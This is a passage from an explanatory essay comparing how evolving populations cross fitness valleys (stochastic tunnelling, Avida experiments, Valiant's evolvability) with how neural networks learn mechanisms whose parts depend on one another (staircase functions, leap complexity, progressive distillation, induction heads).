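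If the first mutation does harm by itself, the population has to cross a fitness valley, because the intermediate form is less fit than both the old form and the improved one. If the first mutation makes no difference, the valley is flat and biologists call it a plateau. A population can get across in two ways:

- **Drift to fixation.** The first mutation spreads by chance to every member of the population. The second then arises in one of them, and selection spreads the pair.
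- **Stochastic tunnelling.** The first mutation stays rare, and its carriers are on their way to dying out. Before they do, one of them produces offspring with the second mutation as well, and selection spreads the pair.

In tunnelling, the population goes from having neither mutation to having both without the first ever becoming common by itself. In *The rate of multi-step evolution in Moran and Wright-Fisher populations*, Proulx (2011) credits the term to a 2003 paper by Natalia Komarova and colleagues. In *Stochastic tunnels in evolutionary dynamics*, Iwasa, Michor and Nowak (2004) studied the process in dividing cells, since some cancers begin only after a cell line has accumulated several mutations. Weissman and colleagues extended the theory to any number of mutations and a wide range of population sizes.

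### How a rare lineage can succeed

Suppose a population contains N asexual organisms, and each of the two needed mutations arises with probability μ per organism per generation. Having both mutations raises fitness by s, while having only the first lowers it by δ. Even a helpful mutation usually dies out by chance while it is rare, and the pair survives this stage with probability about s.

Take a first mutation that costs nothing. Most lineages that carry it die out within a few generations, but about one in T survives for T generations, and by then it has roughly T members. Such a lineage has provided about T² opportunities for the second mutation, counting each member in each generation. Each opportunity succeeds with probability μs, so the lineage will probably succeed if T² reaches 1/(μs). That requires T to be about 1/√(μs), so the probability that any one lineage succeeds is about

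p = √(μs).

A harmful mutation has much worse prospects, because selection rarely lets its lineage grow beyond 1/δ members. Only a fraction δ of lineages get even that far, and those provide about 1/δ² opportunities each. The probability of success is then

p = δ · (1/δ²) · μs = μs/δ.

First mutations arise Nμ times per generation, so the expected wait is 1/(Nμp). This gives

1 / (Nμ√(μs)) if the first mutation is neutral, and

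δ / (Nμ²s) if it is harmful.

The neutral formula holds only when N is well above 1/√(μs) and well below 1/μ. In smaller populations, the first mutation usually drifts to fixation before the second arises. In larger ones, many lineages grow at the same time and the wait follows a different formula. Weissman and colleagues compared their predictions with 500 simulated populations for each combination of settings and found close agreement, although near N = 1/μ the predictions were accurate only to within about 30 per cent.

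Their results closely match those of Iwasa and colleagues. Proulx found that tunnelling is twice as likely in models where the whole population reproduces at once as in models where organisms replace one another one at a time. A factor of two matters little here, because the waits differ by factors of a thousand or more.

### A population of a million

If N is one million, μ is one in 100 million and s is 0.01, then 1/√(μs) is 100,000 and 1/μ is 100 million. N is between these two values, so the neutral formula holds.

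| Effect of the first mutation alone | Chance that one carrier's lineage succeeds | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent advantage | 1 in 100 | 10,000 generations for each step |
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million generations |
| 1 per cent cost | 1 in 100 million | 10 billion generations |

In the first row, success means the mutation survives and spreads. In the other two rows, it means the lineage produces a pair of mutations that survives and spreads.

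When each mutation helps, the population takes about 20,000 generations to get both, plus one or two thousand for each to spread. If the first is neutral, the wait is about 500 times as long, or about 10 million generations. Nearly all of that time passes before the first mutation arises in a lineage that will survive long enough to produce the second, which then takes only about 70,000 generations. Waiting for the first mutation to spread through the whole population by drift would take even longer, because a neutral mutation does so only once every 1/μ, or 100 million, generations.

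A slightly harmful first mutation can tunnel like a neutral one if its disadvantage is well below 2√(μs), which is 2 in 100,000 here. The usual rule, that drift outweighs selection only when the disadvantage is less than one over the population size, would put the limit at 1 in a million. If the first mutation is instead beneficial, but by less than about 1 in 100,000, the second tends to arise before selection has a noticeable effect. So the second part may take as long to arise when the first helps very slightly as when it doesn't help at all.

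### Adding a third part, and a fourth

Weissman and colleagues' formulas also cover cases where nothing improves until three or more mutations are present. With the same population and mutation rate, the waits in generations are:

| Mutations needed | Each one helps | Intermediates neutral | Intermediates cost 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 10 million | 10^10 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 110 million | 10^16 |
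| 4 | 40,000 | 210 million | 10^22 |

If the intermediates are harmful, each extra mutation multiplies the wait by their fitness disadvantage divided by the mutation rate (δ/μ), which is a million here. A population of this size would effectively never acquire three such mutations. If the intermediates are neutral, each extra mutation adds only about 100 million generations. The early mutations drift to fixation one after another, and the population then tunnels through the last step, acquiring the final mutation before the one preceding it has fixed.

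The neutral column makes the problem look easier than it is, because the calculation ignores mutations that reverse earlier ones. These reversals matter little when there are only a few parts, but with many, the population would keep losing neutral parts before it acquired the rest, for the same reason that the ten sites in protein A were intact together only one time in 1,024.

All the figures are for mutations that must arrive in one particular order. If three harmful mutations could arrive in any order, there would be six possible routes and the population would need about a sixth of the time, which is still more than 10^15 generations.

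### Population size and the number of routes

The worked example uses a single population size, and other sizes give very different waits for two mutations:

| Population | First mutation neutral | First mutation costs 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 million | 200 million |
| 1,000 | 100 million | 200 billion |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| 1 million | 10 million | 10 billion |
| 10 billion | 13,000 | 1 million |

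In a population of 100, drift is so strong that a mutation that reduces fitness by 1 per cent spreads almost as easily as a neutral one. At 10,000, selection reliably removes the harmful mutation, but the population is too small to produce many lineages that keep it long enough to gain the second mutation. Very large populations cross the valley by tunnelling because so many mutations arise in every generation. A population of ten billion can acquire a pair of mutations in about 13,000 generations when the first is neutral, so large populations of microbes may do this quite often. Weissman and colleagues conclude that a large population may cross a valley even when it could have taken a path on which every step helps.

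The wait also depends on how many combinations would be useful. The table gives the wait for one particular pair of mutations, but an organism may have many possible improvements. When the routes to them share no intermediate forms, their rates add up. If any one of ten separate pairs would bring the same advantage, the wait for a population of a million falls from 10 million generations to about one million. Calculating the odds of only the pair that evolved therefore underestimates the chance that some useful combination would evolve. We can't say by how much, because biologists know very little about how many such combinations exist in nature.

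### A plateau in training is not a valley

Training steps and generations have no common unit, so we can't directly compare the wait in a network with the wait in a population, but we can compare how each grows with the number of parts. In the product model, with parts that started at 0.01, adding a third part multiplied the wait by about 20, and adding a fourth multiplied it by another 50. In the population of a million, each additional harmful intermediate multiplies the wait by a million, while each neutral one multiplies it by much less.

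The wait grows more slowly in the product model than in the harmful case because all the parts are slightly active from the start, so none depends on another appearing first. A lineage with one harmful mutation also has to compete against healthier organisms, whereas the network's loss never has to rise while the mechanism forms.

The comparison turns against gradient descent if partly built mechanisms do carry a cost. Suppose that training adds weight decay, the penalty on large weights, to the three-part product model. Let the penalty be λ/2 times the sum of the squares of the parts. If all the parts have the same small value w, each one changes at the rate

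dw/dt ≈ w · (w − λ).

The parts grow only if w is already larger than λ. If λ = 0.02 and they start at 0.01, they shrink towards zero, even though the finished mechanism would lower the loss, including the penalty, from 0.50 to 0.03. If they start at 0.03, they grow and training succeeds. Plain gradient descent can't cross this valley however long it runs, while a population would eventually cross one by drift or tunnelling. Noise from random data sampling might push the weights past 0.02 by chance, but nothing in the update rule makes that happen.

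### Changing two matched modules together

The population in these calculations can change only one part at a time unless two mutations happen together. In 2021 the AI researcher Leo Gao used this difference to argue against thinking of gradient descent as a more efficient form of mutation and selection. He described a network with two identical modules and a step that compares their outputs. The network passes the outputs on if they agree and otherwise gives a useless answer.

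Random mutation can hardly ever improve two modules that have to match. A mutation in only one of them breaks the match, and the same mutation is very unlikely to occur in both at the same time. Gradient descent can change both in the same step.

The arithmetic is easy to check if each module is a single number, a or b. Let the loss be

L = ½(1 − (a + b)/2)² + 1000(a − b)²,

where the last term punishes any mismatch. Both modules start at 0, so the loss is 0.5. If a mutation raises a to 0.1 and leaves b alone, the loss jumps to about 10.5. A mutation in one module helps only if it is smaller than about 0.0005. But the gradient has the same entry, −½, for both modules, so gradient descent raises them equally and the mismatch stays at zero.

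One commenter accepted the mathematics but doubted that it would work in practice. Rounding errors would keep the modules from matching perfectly, and the line along which they agree may curve, so training would have to take extremely small steps to stay near it. In the example, the loss curves 8,000 times as sharply across that line as along it. At any learning rate above 0.0005, a tiny mismatch grows with every step. At 0.0005, the modules need about 2,800 steps to get halfway to their target. Another participant replied that modules produced by training would never agree exactly anyway, so any comparison step that worked would have to tolerate small differences. The objection is therefore about how slowly gradient descent would change the modules, and more tolerance would weaken it by permitting larger steps.

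A commenter raised a deeper objection by describing two parts for which changing either one alone barely affects the loss. Both entries in the gradient are then close to zero, so gradient descent barely changes either part, even if changing both would help. The reply was that in a smooth function, if neither change matters by itself, the two together can't matter either. That is true of infinitely small changes but not of larger ones. For instance, at the saddle point of the two-part product model, raising both parts from 0 to 0.5 lowers the loss from 0.50 to 0.28.

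Gao's argument applies to modules that already work and whose joint improvement lowers the loss. It explains how training can keep adjusting two modules that depend on each other, where a single random mutation would usually do damage, but it doesn't explain how training could build them if both started at exactly zero.

### Populations can follow a slope too

Gao's contrast is also too hard on evolution, because it imagines one mutation at a time. A population contains many variants at once, and in traits such as height their small effects add up. The geneticist Russell Lande derived an equation for such traits in 1979:

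Δz̄ = G · β.

Here z̄ is the list of the population's average traits, and Δz̄ is how much they change in one generation. The gradient β gives how fast the logarithm of average fitness would rise with each trait. G is a table of how much each trait varies genetically and how much the traits vary together. The average organism therefore moves uphill much as a network does, but the population responds more strongly in traits with more heritable variation.

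In Gao's example, the equation gives a different result from the one for single mutations. Suppose a and b vary slightly within a population. Mismatched individuals do worse, but a mismatch does as much harm when a is too high as when b is. The effects of these losses on the averages cancel out, and both averages rise together. The population changes two matched traits at once without needing the same mutation in both.

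This works best for traits that can vary by small amounts. A protein often gains an ability through one or two particular mutations, with no halfway version, and the valley calculations describe those cases better. Lande's equation also has the same weakness as gradient descent, because the trait averages do not change when the selection gradient β is zero.

Chance can hide a weak slope in either process. If half of a population of a million carries a variant with an advantage of 1 in 10,000, selection raises its share by 0.000025 in a generation, while drift typically moves it up or down by 0.0005, 20 times as much. The effect of selection grows in proportion to time, but the effect of drift grows only with the square root of time, so the two become equal after about 400 generations. The same calculation applies to a network whose gradient is estimated from random samples of data. If the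 sampling noise in each step is 20 times as large as a steady gradient, their accumulated effects become equal after about 400 steps.

A new mutation can also be lost by chance because it starts as a single copy. Even with an advantage of 1 per cent, it dies out about 99 times in 100, and the population has to wait for it to arise again. A weight with a weak gradient may drift, but it stays in the network, and gradient descent can adjust it when the gradient gets stronger.

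### Does sex solve the problem?

In populations without sex, both mutations have to arise in the same lineage. Recombination, the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, can bring together mutations from two different parents, but it also separates them again when an organism carrying both mates with an organism that has neither.

Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, worked out which effect is stronger. Let r be the probability per generation that recombination separates the two genes. If r is below s, selection spreads the pair faster than recombination breaks it up. If r is above s, recombination breaks up the pair too quickly for it to spread as a unit. Crossing is usually fastest when r is about half of s.

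In one example, with a population of 100 million, the mutations together gave an advantage of 5 per cent, while each alone reduced fitness by only 1 in 20,000. A little recombination let the population acquire the combination about 20 times faster than without sex, whereas frequent recombination made it about 200 times slower. When recombination is frequent, its effects roughly cancel if the intermediates are truly neutral. If they are clearly harmful, the wait grows exponentially with population size, so a large population effectively never acquires the combination.

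Genes on different chromosomes separate half the time, a rate far above any likely value of s. Sex therefore helps most when the two genes are close together on one chromosome. It would do little to help a receptor and its signalling molecule evolve if their genes were far apart and each mutation was harmful alone.

### Starting from a random network

The calculations so far assume that the parts do not exist at the start. In *Circuit design in biology and machine learning* (2025), however, the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank asks how an organism could evolve both the ability to sense something and a response to it, when neither is useful without the other. He answers that a randomly connected network may already carry the sensory information, so that only the response has to evolve.

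Frank illustrates this with reservoir computing, a machine learning technique in which a network's connections are random and never change. Each input disturbs the network's activity, which retains traces of earlier inputs. He fed a signal that rose and fell irregularly into a network of 20 nodes, then fitted a formula to predict the signal a short time ahead from the nodes' activity. The predictions were good, even though the formula used only seven of the nodes and the network's connections had never been adjusted.

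If cells contain networks like this, evolution can start with a part that is already slightly useful by accident, as training does when an untrained transformer spreads its attention evenly. A population that starts this way has no valley to cross, because the first change to the response is already beneficial. Frank's network is a computer model, though, and he offers it as a way such traits could have started, not as the history of any particular trait.

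Large populations tunnel through valleys more easily, but Frank expects them to have fewer spare connections to begin with. Selection outweighs chance more often in large populations, so it should remove unnecessary connections more thoroughly. He therefore expects bacteria to have the fewest spare connections and animals and plants the most, which may give animals and plants more chances to evolve new functions from old networks. He also thinks biologists too readily assume that selection has refined every detail of a circuit. The advantage of a slightly better connection may be too small to overcome drift, and an untidy circuit can still do its job precisely.

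Frank writes that "mostly, we do not know" how closely the circuits built by evolution and gradient descent resemble each other. In one case, he used a trained network as a guide to a possible biological design. He trained a small circuit with 12 adjustable numbers to predict whether a fluctuating input would next rise or fall. It came close to the best possible accuracy, about 80 per cent, by comparing the current input with the previous one.

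Frank then designed a chemical version in which one molecule's level follows the input quickly, another's follows it slowly, and a third molecule responds to the difference between them. The circuit needs both of the first two molecules because neither alone would show whether the input was rising or falling. In a test run, it predicted the direction correctly 72.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.7 per cent for assuming that the last change would continue. Frank says he had not thought of this design until he saw how the trained network worked. But he used a machine-learning algorithm to set the strengths of the circuit's reactions, so the result makes the circuit chemically plausible but doesn't show that mutation and selection could have found it.

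## How much does it matter that simpler tasks are rewarded?

A population waits far longer for a useful pair of mutations when the first one brings no benefit. Biologists can't measure this effect on an organ such as the eye, because they can't make light-sensitive spots useless and run evolution again. But they can run a similar experiment on computer programs that copy themselves and mutate, and computer scientists can run one on neural networks. In both cases, they keep rewarding the hardest task and change whether simpler tasks are rewarded too.

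### Programs that evolve

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida, a software system in which each organism is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the program and 35 did nothing. Copying errors replaced, added or deleted instructions. There was room for 3,600 organisms, so each new copy took the place of an existing one. Programs that ran faster left more copies.

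An organism could speed itself up by reading in strings of 32 ones and zeros and outputting the correct result of a logic function. Nine functions earned a reward, once each, and the rewards multiplied:

| Function | Gives 1 when | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT | The input is 0 | 2 |
| NAND | At least one input is 0 | 2 |
| AND | Both inputs are 1 | 4 |
| OR_N | One chosen input is 1 or the other is 0 | 4 |
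| OR | At least one input is 1 | 8 |
| AND_N | One chosen input is 1 and the other is 0 | 8 |
| NOR | Both inputs are 0 | 16 |
| XOR | The inputs differ | 16 |
| EQU | The inputs are the same | 32 |

Only one of the 26 instructions performs any logic, and it computes NAND. Computing EQU takes at least five NAND operations, along with other instructions that move the intermediate results. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions and could not copy itself. No single mutation in the ancestor could produce even the simplest of the nine functions.

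The researchers then varied which functions earned a reward:

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The 360 populations lived in 36 environments, one for each way of leaving out one or two of the simpler functions. EQU evolved at least once in every environment, so no particular simpler function was essential. The drop from 46 to 34 per cent could be due to chance.

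The populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it even though they tried more genomes, an average of 21.5 million different ones compared with 12.2 million in populations rewarded for all nine functions. Their programs also stayed shorter and reproduced faster. None of the 50 attempts succeeded, but that is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 per cent, so the result doesn't show that EQU was impossible without rewards for simpler functions. The researchers also didn't test intermediate environments, such as ones that rewarded three or four simpler functions, so their results don't show how many rewards a population needs.

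### Harmful steps and necessary parts

In one population, the researchers traced every ancestor of the program that was most common at the end. EQU appeared at the 111th step, counting only generations in which a program differed from its parent. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3 per cent, but two cut it by more than half.

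One of these two mutations left the program unable to perform NAND, and the next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first program that performed EQU, the program could no longer perform it. In 3 of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended in this way on a harmful mutation one step earlier.

In *Evolution*, a commentary on the experiment, Barton and Zuidema (2003) find the harmful steps less surprising than they seem. The organisms are asexual, so a harmful mutation can spread together with a helpful one. Mutations are also very frequent and, as in other fitness valleys, a given pair of mutations arises about 100 times as often when the mutation rate is ten times as high.

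In Avida, a particular instruction changes into another particular instruction about once in 10,000 copies. If the first mutation halves fitness, a population of 3,600 would produce a given pair of mutations about once every 14,000 generations, and each run lasted nearly 16,000 generations of the ancestor. At a mutation rate of one in 100 million, a population of the same size would need more than a trillion generations to produce the pair. The harmful steps in Avida therefore show that evolution can pass through harmful mutations, but not that it commonly does so in nature.

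The researchers also ran a knockout test on the program that first performed EQU, replacing each of its 60 instructions in turn with one that did nothing. EQU failed in 35 cases. By Behe's original definition, these 35 instructions form an irreducibly complex system, even though a single mutation had completed it. Because the experiment recorded every ancestor of the program, we can see that evolution co-opted existing instructions for EQU. Only eight of the 35 came from the original ancestor. Of the other 27, all but one had arisen before any program in the lineage performed EQU, and 22 of the 35 were also necessary for simpler functions that the program could still perform.

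Knockouts can undercount the instructions a program uses, just as they can undercount attention heads. One evolved program seemed to need only 17 instructions for EQU, two fewer than the shortest handwritten version, because some of its instructions were redundant.

### Did the experimenters stack the deck?

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by studying a complex function, EQU, that could be built from simpler, useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such simpler functions, and that EQU never evolved when the simpler functions were not rewarded.

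The reply is correct but incomplete. The experiment tests whether mutation and selection can build a mechanism with dozens of necessary parts if simpler functions are useful, and they can. The successful populations reached EQU by different mutations, so the researchers did not choose the route. In 20 of the 23 successful populations, the mutation that produced EQU also broke at least one existing function.

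But the experiment can't show how often useful simpler functions exist in nature. Barton and Zuidema say the crucial issue is which variants mutation can reach and how fit those variants are. The theory of how variants spread takes the answers to these questions as given. Finding the answers for the flagellum or the clotting system requires evidence about those particular systems.

### A product and a sum

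If each digit is written as +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0, EQU is the product x₁x₂, which is +1 when the two digits match and −1 when they differ. A product of several such inputs is called a parity, because its sign depends on whether the number of −1s is even or odd.

The organisms in Avida had only two inputs to compare, and their difficulty was to assemble a program. In the corresponding problem for neural networks, the network sees many inputs and has to discover which few of them matter. Compare two targets that depend on the same three inputs:

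| x₁, x₂, x₃ | x₁x₂x₃ | x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| +, +, + | +1 | +3 |
| +, +, − | −1 | +1 |
| +, −, + | −1 | −1 |
| +, −, − | +1 | +1 |
| −, +, + | −1 | −3 |
| −, +, − | +1 | −1 |
| −, −, + | +1 | +1 |
| −, −, − | −1 | −1 |

The product is +1 twice and −1 twice in the first four rows, where x₁ is +1, so its average there is zero. Its average is also zero in the last four rows, where x₁ is −1, so x₁ by itself gives no information about the product. The same is true of x₂ and x₃. Knowing two of the inputs doesn't help predict the product either, because the third still decides the sign.

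The sum averages +1 when x₁ is +1, and −1 when x₁ is −1, so a network can detect that x₁ matters. At first x₂ and x₃ show no correlation with the sum. But once the network treats the cases with x₁ = +1 separately, the target in those cases is

1 + x₂ + x₂x₃,

which does correlate with x₂. When x₂ is +1 as well, the target becomes 2 + x₃, and x₃ is visible too. With the product, fixing x₁ at +1 leaves x₂x₃, which correlates with neither remaining input.

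The average squared error shows how much each step pays:

| Terms learned so far | Error on the product | Error on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| x₁ | 1 | 2 |
| x₁ and x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| x₁, x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃ | 0 | 0 |

(For the product, the error stays at 1 only if the network gives the useless terms no weight in its output.) The product resembles the environment that rewarded only EQU, and the sum resembles the one that also rewarded simpler functions.

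### Staircases and leaps

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, called sums of this kind staircases. They trained the same five-layer network, with 30 inputs, on a staircase of ten terms and on its last term alone, the product of ten inputs. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly, picking up its terms in order from shortest to longest, but made no progress on the product alone.

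The terms don't have to form a single chain. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, studied two-layer networks that see d inputs, of which only a few matter. They proved that such a network can learn from a number of training examples proportional to d only if the terms can be put in an order in which each adds at most one new input. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ qualifies because the single inputs come first, but x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ does not. They also proved that the condition is nearly sufficient, meaning that it is insufficient only for exceptional choices of the terms' coefficients.

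Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended this to targets with larger gaps. They define the leap of a target as the largest number of new inputs that any term adds, when the terms are in the most favourable order. For a leap of L, they expect training to take roughly d^(L−1) steps, or d steps if L is 1. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, this gives:

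| Target | Leap | Steps | With 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | d | 100 |
| Product of six inputs | 6 | d⁵ | 10 billion |
| The same, plus x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
| Full staircase up to six inputs | 1 | d | 100 |

Rewarding one well-placed intermediate term makes the product of six inputs about a million times faster to learn. Rewarding the other intermediate terms as well speeds up learning by only another factor of 100. So the largest gap between rewarded steps matters more than the number of steps. This may explain why leaving out one or two rewards made little difference in Avida, where other simpler functions could fill the gap, although the theory does not cover Avida.

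The scaling law is partly a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved it for a class of functions whose inputs follow a bell curve. Their proof assumes a two-layer network whose layers are trained one after the other, with weights kept within fixed limits. They also ran a simulation with ordinary training and 100 inputs, in which the target's terms contained 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs. The error fell in stages, with a plateau before each new term, as the theory predicts.

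A similar pattern appears when models are rewarded for a correct final answer. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, to train models to multiply numbers of different lengths. When the training problems covered a smooth range of lengths, the models progressed steadily from short numbers to long ones. When there were wide gaps between the lengths, the models went for long periods without improving on the longer problems, and sometimes the plateau persisted.

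### What happens during the plateau?

Networks can learn a product without any reward for simpler terms if the product has few enough inputs. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on products of two to four inputs, hidden among up to 30. Every kind succeeded under some settings, usually improving suddenly after a long plateau.

Barak and colleagues give several reasons to think the networks were not searching at random until they hit on the right inputs. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first attempt as on any later one, so some runs should finish very early, but none did in a million trials. The time a network took depended mostly on its initial weights and very little on which examples it saw. Making the network larger also helped less than it would help a random search, where extra units would allow more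 guesses in parallel.

The networks were following a very weak signal instead. A small case shows where it comes from. Suppose that there are five inputs and the target is x₁x₂. A single unit adds up all five inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. At first every weight is 1. Training raises the weight on an input if that input tends to agree with the target while the unit is active, which means that its product with the target is positive on average:

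- **For x₁**, the product with the target is x₁ · x₁x₂ = x₂. The unit is active only when most inputs are +1, so x₂ is usually +1 in those cases. Averaged over all inputs, counting inactive cases as zero, the signal is 3/16.
- **For x₃**, which is irrelevant, the product is x₁x₂x₃. When the unit is active, this is −1 slightly more often than +1, and the signal is −1/16.

By symmetry, x₂ gets the same signal as x₁, and x₄ and x₅ get the same signal as x₃. So training raises the two relevant weights and lowers the others, although no input by itself correlates with the target. The signal exists because the unit responds to combinations of inputs even before training.

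When the target is a product of k inputs among d, the difference between relevant and irrelevant inputs shrinks quickly as k or d grows. The difference is of order d^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting it among random variation takes about d^(k−1) examples. With 100 inputs, that is about 100 examples for a product of two, a million for four and 10 billion for six.

Barak and colleagues confirmed that the weights change during the plateau. The largest change in any weight grew steadily while the loss and accuracy hardly moved, and this measure distinguished networks learning a product from networks trained on random labels. They also analysed an idealised network that multiplies several sums together, as the product model multiplies its parts. With three or more sums and many inputs, its error rate stays at or above 49 per cent for almost all of its training.

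Gradient descent can use a signal of partial progress that Avida's organisms lacked when only EQU was rewarded. This difference comes partly from the scoring rather than from evolution itself. A program that got 31 of the 32 digits right received no reward, whereas a loss can reflect a tiny improvement averaged over many examples.

### Learning from a half-trained teacher

A network halfway through learning a product can provide the missing steps for another network. In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied distillation, in which a small student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher. The task was to compute the product of six of the 100 inputs. The teacher had 50,000 units in its hidden layer and the student had 100.

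The teacher's accuracy rose suddenly between about 9.7 and 10.8 million training steps. Panigrahi and colleagues trained students for a million steps on one saved copy of the teacher, and then on the finished teacher:

| Saved copy of the teacher | Did the student learn the product? |
|---|---|
| Start of the sudden rise | No |
| Middle of the rise | Yes, with 100 per cent accuracy |
| End of the rise | No |

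The copy from the middle of the rise still made many mistakes, but its answers correlated with each of the six relevant inputs, although the correct answers do not. A student could therefore use these answers to find out which inputs mattered, and then learn the product from the finished teacher. The correlations faded as the teacher improved, so a very accurate teacher was less helpful for finding the relevant inputs than a mediocre one.

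Panigrahi and colleagues proved that, for a simplified form of training, a student with access to a suitable intermediate copy of the teacher needs about 2^k · d² examples to learn a task that depends on k of d inputs. A student that learns only from a sufficiently accurate finished teacher needs at least about d^(k−1). For six inputs among 100, ignoring constants, that is 640,000 examples compared with at least 10 billion.

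They concluded that the finished teacher did not provide these steps. Its answers didn't, but Gupta and Karmalkar (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction*, found the missing information in its hidden layer. They first trained the student's hidden layer to match random mixtures of the teacher's hidden-layer activity, then trained the whole student on the teacher's answers. This student learned the same product of six inputs, which a student trained only on the answers had failed to learn after two million examples. The teacher's hidden layer still gives more weight to the relevant inputs, even though its output no longer correlates with any of them individually.

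The saving does not account for training the teacher, which had to learn the product without such help. Evolution has no close equivalent to a teacher, because a population can't be guided by the intermediate forms of a lineage that has already succeeded. Bacteria can, however, acquire some finished parts by gene transfer.

### Evolution as learning from correlations

Correlations matter to gradient descent because they are the only information about the target that the average gradient contains. Let f be the network's output, g the target, and the loss the average of ½(f − g)². For any weight w, the gradient is

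average of f · ∂f/∂w − average of g · ∂f/∂w.

The first average does not involve the target. The second is the correlation between the target and ∂f/∂w, and ∂f/∂w depends only on the network and its inputs.

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant described evolution in similar terms in *Evolvability* (2009). In his model, an organism is a rule r that responds to each set of conditions x with +1 or −1, and an ideal rule g gives the best response. The organism's performance is the average of g(x) · r(x), which is 1 if it always responds correctly and 0 if it does no better than chance. Each generation proceeds as follows:

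1. **Mutation.** The organism produces a limited number of variants.
2. **Trial.** Each variant meets a limited sample of conditions, which gives an estimate of its performance.
3. **Selection.** If some variants are clearly better than the parent, one of them takes over. Otherwise one that performs about as well does.

Valiant calls a class of ideal rules evolvable if organisms can come close to any rule in it within a limited number of generations, variants and trials. For rules with d inputs, these numbers can grow no faster than some fixed power of d, such as d³, which rules out 2^d.

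Vitaly Feldman proved in *Evolvability from Learning Algorithms* (2008) that the evolvable classes are exactly those that can be learned from correlations alone. A learner of this kind can propose any rule and find out roughly how well it correlates with the target, but never sees individual examples. Selection in the model responds only to performance, which is a correlation, so such a learner can imitate evolution. For the converse, Feldman constructed mutations that make a lineage test the learner's queries and record the answers in its own program.

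Parities are hard for both because any two different parities have a correlation of zero, so the squares of a rule's correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1. A proposed rule can therefore have a correlation of 0.1 or more, in either direction, with at most 100 of them. If the learner can't detect anything weaker, each answer of "no correlation" rules out at most 100 possibilities. With 100 inputs, there are 161,700 products of three, so the learner may need more than 1,600 questions. There are 17 trillion products of ten, which may require about 170 billion questions.

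Products of three inputs are evolvable in Valiant's sense because their number grows only as d³, where d is the number of inputs. Parities in general are not, because their number doubles with each extra input. A staircase avoids this problem because it has a detectable correlation at every step. Abbe and colleagues proved in their 2023 paper that, for inputs of ±1, a learner limited to correlations needs at least about d^L queries to learn a target with leap L.

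Valiant's model leaves out much of biology. Its ideal rule never changes, and its original form has no sexual reproduction. A clearly harmful variant can never take over, which rules out the route by which one Avida lineage lost NAND and gained EQU. But the model also allows mutation to follow any efficient procedure, including Feldman's, which is far more sophisticated than random changes to DNA. So a proof that a class is not evolvable is stronger evidence about this kind of selection than a proof that a class is evolvable.

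The limit is less strict for real training, which uses individual examples rather than exact averages. Barak and colleagues note that a learner can find a parity from error-free examples by solving simultaneous equations. The 2021 paper by Abbe and colleagues cites proofs that specially designed networks can carry out such methods during ordinary gradient descent, but these networks are very unlike the ones people normally train.

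### Does ordinary text contain a staircase?

Training on text rewards many skills simpler than induction. A language model can lower its loss by learning which words are common, which words tend to follow one another, and which have already appeared in a passage. The question is whether any of these skills makes induction heads easier to learn.

The closest evidence from natural text comes from Panigrahi and colleagues, who trained a BERT model with 12 attention heads per layer on Wikipedia and books. Its loss fell rapidly after an initial plateau. Around the middle of the fall, its predictions relied most heavily on nearby words, and later it made more use of distant ones. A second model, with four heads per layer, became more accurate when it was trained to imitate a series of saved copies of the first, starting with one from the middle of the fall, than when it imitated only the finished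 model.

Gupta and Karmalkar also improved a small BERT model's accuracy on Wikipedia by training it to match the layers of a fully trained teacher model in order. On artificial sentences, matching the layers in order worked better than matching only the last hidden layer, which suggests that the order of the steps matters, not just the extra information.

Both results suggest that language contains easier patterns that help a network learn harder ones. But neither study measured induction heads, and BERT fills in missing words using the text on both sides, whereas an induction head predicts what comes next. The theory of leaps doesn't establish whether easier patterns help induction heads form either, because it assumes that the inputs are independent, and words in a sentence are not.

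Other experiments give mixed evidence. Induction heads form in artificial tasks that reward nothing else, such as Muşat and colleagues' task, so a network doesn't need the extra rewards in natural text to form the head. Those rewards could still affect how soon it forms, and previous-token heads may provide one useful step toward it. But in Edelman and colleagues' task, networks learned the induction head sooner when a simpler method of prediction no longer worked, so some easy rewards may delay it.

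Nobody seems to have tested this directly on natural text. One test would be to exclude from the loss any word that a model could predict from the preceding word alone, and see whether induction heads form later than usual. Another would be to teach a small language model using checkpoints of a larger one, saved while the larger model's induction heads were forming, and see whether the small model's induction heads form sooner than they do with a fully trained teacher.

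## Can a mechanism be undone once its parts depend on one another?

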